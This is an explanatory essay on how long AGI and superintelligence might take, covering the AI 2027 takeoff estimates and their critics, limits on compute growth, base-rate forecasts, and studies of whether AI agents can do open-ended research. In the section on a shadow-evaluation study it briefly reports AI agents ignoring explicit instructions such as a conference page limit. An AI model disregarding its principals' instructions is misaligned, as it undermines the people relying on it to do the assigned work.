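The list of milestones does not include AGI, but AGI must come well before ASI, since it only has to match skilled humans, while ASI has to far surpass the best of them. The 95 years start only once an AI is vastly better than any human at AI research.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) may already be close to AGI. In the discussion of Steve Newman's April 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggested that a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If that is right, AGI would arrive at about the same time as the SAR, about four years of human-only research after the superhuman coder. Newman was startled, because "AI researcher" suggests a much narrower system.

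In the AI Futures Project's newer model, TED-AI normally comes after the SAR, although the group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described TED-AI as the group's working definition of AGI. TED-AI is a higher bar than matching skilled humans, so it gives a late estimate for AGI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers allow a rough estimate of how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to AGI. They valued the spread from AI research to every other cognitive task at half a jump. Starting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), with 15 years of total effort, half a jump takes 7.5 years of human-only research. AGI would then arrive about 4 to 12 human-only years after the superhuman coder, which is much nearer to a decade than a century.

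The later end depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to law, medicine and business. Kokotajlo and Lifland said little in the forecast to justify their half jump, and one of the forecasters admitted in the same discussion that they had not got around to justifying it. The argument was that an AI able to manage long, varied research projects has learned habits that work in other fields, and that an AI that learns efficiently can pick up the skills it lacks.

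Newman doubts that research on algorithms alone would be enough. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, a self-driving car company that has spent about twenty years improving its cars by watching them on real roads. Its engineers learned that idle cars would honk at one another through the night only after they rented a parking lot in San Francisco. If an AI can master business strategy only by running businesses, it may likewise need years of experience that research on algorithms can't replace. That would delay AGI as well as ASI, because AGI also needs broad abilities.

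The takeoff forecast leaves out the years before the superhuman coder, which are also part of the human-led route. A companion forecast put the median time from mastering RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, to the superhuman coder at 30 to 75 months, depending on the forecaster. Lifland pointed out to Newman that those figures assume compute keeps growing, so they can't be combined with estimates that hold it fixed.

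### Why the medians do not add up to 118 years

The three medians, 4, 19 and 95 years, add up to 118 years, and Newman's essay gives the time to ASI as "well over a century". Newman acknowledges in a footnote that adding the medians is probably not valid.

Adding the medians of skewed estimates usually gives too low a total. Suppose a project has two steps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 100 years. The median for each step is 4 years, so the medians add up to 8. But if the steps are independent, at least one takes 100 years in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the median total is 101 years.

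On the podcast, Lifland gave median dates of 2032 for the full automation of coding and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

The error from adding medians shrinks when slow steps tend to go together. If both steps in the example always had the same outcome, the medians would add exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same formula for all their stretches, so a slow path to the SAR makes the later stretches slow too. Combining their distributions for the last two stretches gives a median of roughly 130 years from SAR to ASI, compared with 114 from adding the medians. The corrected total is in the same range, and AGI still comes near the beginning of that period.

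### Guesses in a row

The most obvious objection is that the figures come from judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. They could at least ask a few researchers at AI companies how much AI affects research speed, but they had almost no source to consult for the human-only years. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland called this the method's biggest weakness and said that Kokotajlo had supplied some of the numbers and he himself had extrapolated to the other milestones.

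In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman objects that most of the guesses come one after another. Each passes its error on to the next, whereas errors can partly cancel when several methods estimate the same quantity. Newman therefore trusts the final result much less than any single step. By the same logic, the 4-year estimate deserves more confidence than the 95-year one, which builds on it. Newman also expects any plan this complex to run into delays. Greenblatt replied that the human-only times were already quite long, which is true of the later stages but less so of the first.

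Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thought the estimate was far too long. In the scenario's October 2027, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) think at 57 times human speed, or about 1.6 million years of human thought in one month. Byrnes asked what all those researchers were supposed to be doing each day.

One of the forecasters answered that copies working in parallel get much less done than their number suggests. On a pessimistic view of teamwork, the month's labour is closer to 100 people working for 250 years. Many of those years would go into ideas that lead nowhere, and into getting more out of the few experiments the chips allow. The forecaster also noted that leading companies already spend hundreds or a few thousand researcher-years a year on AI. The remaining gap seemed larger than one year of progress at that rate, though the forecaster was not more than 90%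 sure of this.

Byrnes expects much less work because he expects a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he defends the older idea that a small team could build a system that becomes superintelligent very quickly. He doubts that today's language models can reach superintelligence, and thinks it will take very little research to get from the first impressive version of their successor to ASI. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* objects that many of the standard arguments for gradual progress also apply to a new kind of AI. Even if Byrnes is right, only the final stretch of research would be shorter. Unaided humans would still have to find the new kind of AI, which could itself take decades.

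The computational physicist who writes as titotal mainly criticized the companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, so the criticism does not bear directly on the estimates of 4, 19 and 95 years. titotal argued that very different curves fit the same past data, that the model reproduced the past poorly, and that nobody should make life decisions based on it.

The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They conceded a bug and several weaknesses and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With all the corrections, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model moved back from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The bug titotal had pointed out accounted for nine months of the delay.

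The forecasters did not concede the larger criticism. People already make choices that depend on when AGI comes, such as whether to start law school, and the forecasters argued that an imperfect model combined with intuition serves them better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of publishing the forecast, but it does little to support the estimate of how many years humans would need without AI help. The forecast of the superhuman coder at least extrapolated a measured trend, and no comparable record exists for how fast humans improve an AI that is already better than they are.

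### What replaced the method

The forecasters have since abandoned the method. In December 2025 they merged the two forecasts into the AI Futures Model, which no longer uses a guess at the human-only time between milestones as an input. Instead, it simulates research, with separate parts for coding and research taste. In the model, progress depends on both the experiments a company can run and its skill in choosing them, and each further gain in software takes more accumulated research than the last.

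The old method relied heavily on the guess that humans would take about four years to get from superhuman coder to SAR, because the forecasters used that guess to derive r, which helped to set the later stretches. The AI Futures Project now calls that derivation crude. It instead estimates how quickly AI acquires research taste, partly from how fast AI systems have passed through the range of human ability on other tasks. Each doubling of AI's research speedup took about 30% less time than the one before under the old estimate, but would typically take 20% longer under the new one if taste alone were improving.

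The forecasters also corrected how they treated diminishing returns before the superhuman coder. The takeoff forecast had allowed for ideas getting harder to find, but the companion forecast had assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research once would keep software improving twice as fast forever. Fixing this, along with a related overestimate of early speedups, moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later. With changes to other assumptions, the total delay was about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 on Lifland's median settings.

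The new model also lets the company's chips and staff grow, although more slowly than before. The 95-year estimate depended on both staying fixed, so the new model has no updated version of it.

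## How long human-led research would take if compute and staff keep growing

Human-led research goes faster when companies can keep adding chips and staff. How much faster depends on how long that growth lasts, and many forecasters expect it to slow around 2030.

### What a year of current growth is worth

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is a little faster than the fourfold rate 80,000 Hours gives. Training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more computing power every year.

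Software progress is harder to measure. The usual estimate of threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025 that caught up with earlier leaders. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

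Companies rarely publish how many researchers they have, so the staff figures cover all employees. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated that the number of employees was growing 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind.

The table shows how many years it would take to match one recent year if compute grew by only 50% a year and software improved at the cautious threefold rate. 80,000 Hours thinks 50% may be all the chip industry can manage from 2029.

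| Case | Compute, growth a year | Software, growth a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Years needed to match one recent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent years | 5× | 3× | 15× | 1 |
| Compute slows, software does not | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 1.8 |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 1.5× | 1.3× | 2× | 4 |

One recent year of progress would therefore take roughly two to four years if inputs grew slowly. This estimate depends on how much software progress needs growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, and much of the rest appeared only as the runs grew. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times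 as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient when both used thirty times as much compute.

If gains like these need ever-larger runs, software progress will slow when compute growth does. The link is probably looser than that, because Epoch AI also credits much of the recent progress to better training data. The 80,000 Hours estimate falls between the two slow cases in the table. It expects two years' progress to take three to five years if compute growth slows, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows sharply.

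### Why the growth may slow

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that investment, compute, data, chips and power can probably all keep growing at current rates until 2030. But growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months and extending them further no longer makes economic sense.

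Money is the most obvious limit. Heninger and Kidd extrapolated the capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised. If that trend continued, the three would have received about $23 trillion by July 2030, more than all the world's sovereign wealth funds hold. By July 2033, Anthropic alone would have needed more than the world's total wealth. Growth can continue only if AI companies earn most of the money themselves.

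AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than they predicted. OpenAI's 2025 projections implied its revenue would grow about 1.5 times a year up to 2029. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew even faster.

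Chip factories are harder to speed up. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. If AI chip production doubled again, TSMC would have no more capacity to divert from phones. It would then need new factories, which depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that even with ASML running at full capacity, chip production might grow by only about 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, as in the table.

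Bigger projects also take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company buying tens of thousands of chips waits about half a year, while a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar stock of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects growth in the world's AI compute to fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. At that rate, training compute would take seven years to grow as much as it did in one recent year.

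Electricity is a softer limit. AI chips may use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would need 40% or more, and power plants take years to build. But power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

The supply of trained people runs out last. If current trends held, Anthropic would have 2.4 million employees by July 2033, more than Walmart has today, and 600 billion by July 2047. Heninger and Kidd chose 2047 because it was the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If that date is right, hiring must slow long before machines can do every task.

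### AGI soon or much later

80,000 Hours concludes from these limits that either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows markedly. It reasons that nobody knows how much more compute AGI needs, so the next tenfold increase is about as likely to be enough as the one after it. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and another 10,000-fold increase would take about 23 years at 50% a year. A year of fivefold growth is therefore about four times as likely to bring AGI as a year of 50% growth.

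Such forecasts are closer in shape to one hump followed by a long tail than to the two humps people often describe. A second hump would appear only if something later, such as a new kind of AI, sped progress up again. Either way, a single median date is a poor summary, because it can fall in years when AGI is not especially likely.

80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes, including decades of slow progress. It warns that these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day. It also assumes some help from AI, so an early date would be less likely if humans did all the research.

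The best reply is that recent progress has been faster than the growth in compute can explain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, says that before 2024 the length of the software tasks AI could complete grew about 3.3-fold a year, roughly in step with compute. Since then it has grown about tenfold a year, although growth in total training compute did not speed up to match. After two years at the new pace, AI could do tasks about ten times as long as the old trend would have allowed. If researchers can keep finding such gains without much more compute, a shortage of chips need not stall them.

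Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. A company can make that shift only once, so the post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But as of October 2026, 80,000 Hours still put the doubling time at four months, down from seven before 2024, and argued that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two.

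Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled what happens if progress does depend on compute. In their model, the length of task an AI can complete depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute and become less productive as ideas get harder to find. Once growth is steady, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, so if growth in total research compute halves, growth in task length halves too.

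They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope fitted both families well. They then applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay would be about seven years at 80% reliability.

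The model assumes that extra researchers, whether human or AI, contribute nothing unless compute grows too. It also assumes that task length had been growing at a constant pace, but growth has sped up since 2024. The delays it predicts are therefore probably too long, though some delay still seems likely because there is evidence that software gains depend on scale.

How much a slowdown in compute growth would matter depends on how close AI is to AGI when the slowdown starts. If AGI required ten times more compute than was available in 2030, growth of 50% a year would supply it in just under six years. A thousandfold gap would take 17 years to close, so human-led research would reach AGI in the late 2040s. Better software would shorten both waits.

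### Research as a series of trials

All these estimates depend on judging how far away AGI is. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoided that judgement. He asked what someone should believe who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has heard each year only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. (He defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.)

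The simplest answer treats each year as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases amounts to imagining one success and one failure before the trials began. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the next *m* trials all fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2026, researchers had tried for 70 years without building AGI. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI in the next year, and a chance of 71/(71 + *m*) that it takes more than *m* further years. The latter falls to one half when *m* is 71, so the rule gives AGI an even chance by 2097. That is close to 2098, the date researchers gave in 2024 for full automation of labour, although the calculation uses no information about AI except its age.

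Davidson thought the rule had serious faults. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance within the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year chance to 99% with no change in the evidence.

He therefore set the chance of success in the first year much lower, at about 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious technologies took. That makes the calendar-year forecast far longer. After 70 years without success, it would take another 369 years to reach an even chance of AGI.

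Laplace's rule gives a shorter wait for AGI when each trial is a unit of research effort, because effort has been growing. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. If research effort does the same, the next two years will contain about as many researcher-years as all the years before them, and the rule would give AGI an even chance by the end of 2028. That estimate is too optimistic, because the same method implies that the first researcher-year of AI research had a 50% chance of producing AGI.

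Davidson instead counted percentage increases in total effort and chose more conservative starting odds. In 2021, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for compute. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, after allowing for a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

Using compute doublings instead of calendar years as trials shortens the estimated wait for AGI only while compute keeps growing fast. If, for illustration, training compute has doubled 70 times since 1956 and each doubling is a trial under Laplace's rule, an even chance of AGI requires 71 more doublings. These would take 31 years if compute grew fivefold a year, which is about 2.3 doublings. If growth dropped to 50% a year after 2030, they would take about 110 years, longer than the wait when each calendar year is a trial.

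Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI can do. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term odds too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, the evidence he left out supports an earlier date. The method counts every year since 2021 as another failure to build AGI, although in 2026 AI solved open problems in mathematics and did much of the programming at AI companies. It is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but forecasters now have much more evidence to use.

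### Erdil's twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or 2045, for automating all remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. That milestone is close to AGI because remote jobs consist almost entirely of cognitive work.

He based the forecast on revenue, reasoning that AI able to do all remote work should earn about as much as the people who do it now. In the United States, pay for jobs that people can do from home comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled that up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, and got a threshold of about $20 trillion.

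NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that threshold in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing exponentially. But its revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, and if that continued, reaching the threshold would take centuries. Erdil assumed a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He cited the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

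He also expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces, because computers beat people most easily at work that human brains did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic, and their advantage shrinks as they take on more of what people do well. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's chips together had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains, by his estimate of 10^15 operations per second per brain. Twenty years of cheaper chips and very heavy spending would bring the total to about ten times that of all brains.

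Revenue growth has not slowed yet. According to 80,000 Hours, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, when it reached about $100 billion a year. If it tripled every year, it would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in about five years.

Even so, if his rule applies to these companies from now on, their growth rate will fall by 30% with every doubling of revenue. They would then reach the threshold in about 21 years if growth starts at threefold, or about 14 if it starts at 5.5-fold. Eighteen months of rapid growth have therefore barely changed the forecast for anyone who still believes the rule. But growth has sped up as revenue has doubled, which is the opposite of what the rule predicts.

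Current AI capabilities give Erdil's view mixed support. He expected AI to have little speed advantage over people on long, messy tasks. In May 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said AI agents were doing finance work in hours or days that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months. But in September the best models could manage software tasks of only about three hours at 80% reliability, and most jobs involve longer and less clearly defined work. If AI remains unable to do such work, his estimate of two decades is plausible.

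### Ten steps that multiply to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave the most pessimistic numerical estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
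| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
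| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, and they invite readers to substitute their own estimates. They also argue that the steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI.

Much of the pessimism comes from the definition. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies use on a large scale. An expensive AGI that exists only in a data centre would need just the algorithms and the fast learning, and their figures put the chance of both by 2043 at 24%.

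They thought an AI might not be able to compress the years of step-by-step feedback through which people learn many skills. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments has since compressed much of that feedback for programming, where the best models complete half of the tasks that take experts 16 hours. It has not yet done so for much messier work. Even if both software steps were certain, the total probability would rise only to 1.7%.

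The estimate of the compute needed to run AGI has held up less well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure, though they allowed that AGI might need far more or far less. By their estimate, all the NVIDIA chips in the world at the end of 2024 could have run between 4 and 40 human equivalents. Companies now run teams of thousands of AI agents on single projects, so Erdil's lower figure looks much closer to correct, at least for software work.

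They also expected chips to become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient in 15 years, but the current trend of 49% a year would make them about 400 times as cost-efficient.

If we also assume low running costs, their total comes to about 10%. It is no higher because of the difficulty of building robots and factories and the risk of war, regulation and other disruptions. These obstacles could well determine whether AI transforms the economy by 2043, but robots and mass production have little effect on when the first AGI arrives.

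## Whether AI that falls short of AGI can do the remaining research

AI can shorten the human-led route to AGI only if it can do research before it becomes AGI, and so far it is much better at running experiments than at choosing them.

### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Almost every step in carrying out an experiment can be checked quickly. Code passes or fails its tests, and a new training method produces more or fewer errors than the old one. Developers can therefore train a model on this work by reinforcement learning, with a program scoring each attempt.

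AI has improved very fast at this kind of work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gathered these scores in May 2026 for *Automating AI Research*.

| Task | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Compete in 75 machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
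| Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

A person would need four to eight hours to make that training program four times as fast. AI was still worse than people at the harder task of improving a small language model by training it further. In April, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the model made by researchers at leading companies scored 51%.

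Nobody has a comparable score for research taste. If a scientist picks one of forty possible experiments for next week's computing time, the result shows how that experiment went, but not how the other thirty-nine would have gone. It may take a year to tell whether the choice was good, because other people first have to try building on the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the same problem in mathematics, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a mathematician has to find the important questions while looking at almost none of the unimportant ones. Ord compares this to finding hypotheses worth testing in science. There is no good benchmark for this skill, so developers also lack a good reward for training AI in it.

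### Two unpublished papers

The most direct test of whether AI can do open-ended research is a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It introduced shadow evaluation, in which an AI agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

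They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables have changed in kind. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credits to run on, further credits for renting chips, and full access to the web.

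The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

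The agents also began with reasonable ideas, which the authors recognised as close to their own early approaches, but gave up on them after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

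Feedback did not help the agents much. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the conference's page limit.

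Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would fail. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and NeurIPS rejects most papers that people submit. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

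But the scores were too low for a little bias to explain. When the team repeated the test on the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, that agent made most of the same mistakes, although it used its whole budget in just over two days. The logs also show in detail how the agents went wrong, which is better evidence than the two verdicts.

The result may already be out of date. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do AI research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. In trial runs, the same agents did much worse with their reasoning turned off, which suggests more capable models would do better.

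### Larger tests of the same ability

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 152 papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2026 ICLR conference. They gave the agent the earlier work each paper drew on and a general research direction, then measured how closely its ideas matched the one the humans had pursued. In separate tests, the agent designed experiments for the humans' idea and wrote up the humans' findings.

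On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.29 for its best idea on each paper, 0.36 for experiment design and 0.65 for writing. It identified the broad problem fairly often but rarely found the method. In a sample of 20 papers, 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined pieces of the earlier work, while none of the humans' ideas did.

These scores measure similarity to the published paper, not quality. A second group of good scientists with the same reading list would also propose something different and lose points for it. Si and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an old model by late 2026, because its training data ended before the papers appeared.

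Results from the AI Scientist, a system that runs a whole project from idea to finished paper, give more reason for optimism. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), its papers have improved with each generation of models and with the computing power used per paper. Recent ones come close to what a conference workshop would accept, though another AI judged them, and workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. Kirgis and colleagues tested only one point on this upward trend.

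### The objection that AGI needs a new idea

Some people think that even if AI learns to choose good experiments of the kind companies run today, it would not reach AGI, because no refinement of today's methods can get there.

The LessWrong essay *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* argues that improving today's language models does not require real innovation, and that most of the work has a clear measure of success, such as a better benchmark score. An automated system could therefore try many variations and discard the failures. Language models might then speed up their own improvement enormously and quickly reach the limit of the method.

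The essay predicts that a system at that limit would be very odd. It might do in minutes a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, and still be unable to think of anything new. The essay puts the probability of an impressive version of this outcome at about 5%. It gives about 80% to a less exciting future, in which language models either reach a disappointing limit or can't automate even their own improvement, and the remaining 15% to language models becoming generally intelligent.

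Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued that language models were already close to a plateau short of AGI, citing the small gains in the models of early 2025. Progress in mathematics and programming since then makes that claim look wrong, but it doesn't settle whether AI can produce the kind of idea that starts a new field.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, most of which people haven't found. Evolution found them through a long, enormous search with rich feedback on how well each design worked. A person who knew everything a language model knows could do far more with that knowledge, which suggests that the model lacks something basic.

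Abram Demski, who took the other side of that discussion, agreed with much of this but disputed what follows from it. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail repeatedly and try again. AI with serious weaknesses can also help with the search if it is good at the parts of research that matter most. Demski gave the example of models that, when asked to prove a new theorem, made basic logical errors that were getting harder to spot. Within about a year and a half, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

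François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, makes the best-known version of the objection. He thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he said that training on ever more data had stopped improving how well models generalise. His test ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI into simple video games with no instructions. In Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said models got lost in these games because they rely on memory, and that they know more than any person but are bad at recombining what they know to make sense of something new.

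That evidence was out of date about six months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on September 3 the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes. With OpenAI's software it scored 99.9%, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it needed about half as many moves as people did. Models can now work out an unfamiliar game. Chollet had already said that a near-perfect score would not mean human-level ability, because the games take minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades. Nobody has a test of that longer learning that is as easy to score.

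The broadest support for the objection comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted for a March 2025 report. The forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes the main result, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the report identified, including poor long-term planning, the inability to keep learning and the lack of a human-like memory for events.

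The survey question was about scaling, which is only part of what AI companies do. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may still expect AGI soon if they expect researchers to find the missing pieces quickly. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that two thirds of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies. They also answered well before the results of 2026. The survey is good evidence that most experts thought AGI needed new ideas, but it did not cover how long finding them would take or whether AI could help.

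### How long a new idea might take

Astral Codex Ten's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs an idea as important as the transformer. It estimates the wait for that idea with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *n* years will probably last about *n* more. By this rule, the chance that the wait will last more than *t* further years is *n*/(*n* + *t*).

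The transformer is nine years old, so the next equally important idea has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An idea as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, has a 50% chance of arriving within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. By the same formula, the chance of waiting more than a century is about 8% for an idea as important as the transformer and 14% for one as important as deep learning.

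This is nearly the same calculation as applying Laplace's rule to the years since 1956, and it has the same weakness of using almost no information except elapsed time. It also estimates the wait for only one idea. If AGI needs a series of ideas, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, and each depends on the one before, the waits add up.

People made all the discoveries on the essay's list, so the estimate describes roughly how fast people come up with such ideas. AI that could only build and test what people thought of would probably bring AGI sooner, because a scientist could try many more unusual ideas in a year. But it might not bring AGI much sooner if a lack of good ideas slows research much more than testing does.

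### The lesson from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

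The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent groups confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI research will soon change the way mathematics has. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value one good new concept more than many solved problems. AI companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models more capable, and they don't much care why it works. An AI that can persistently combine known ideas until something works would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

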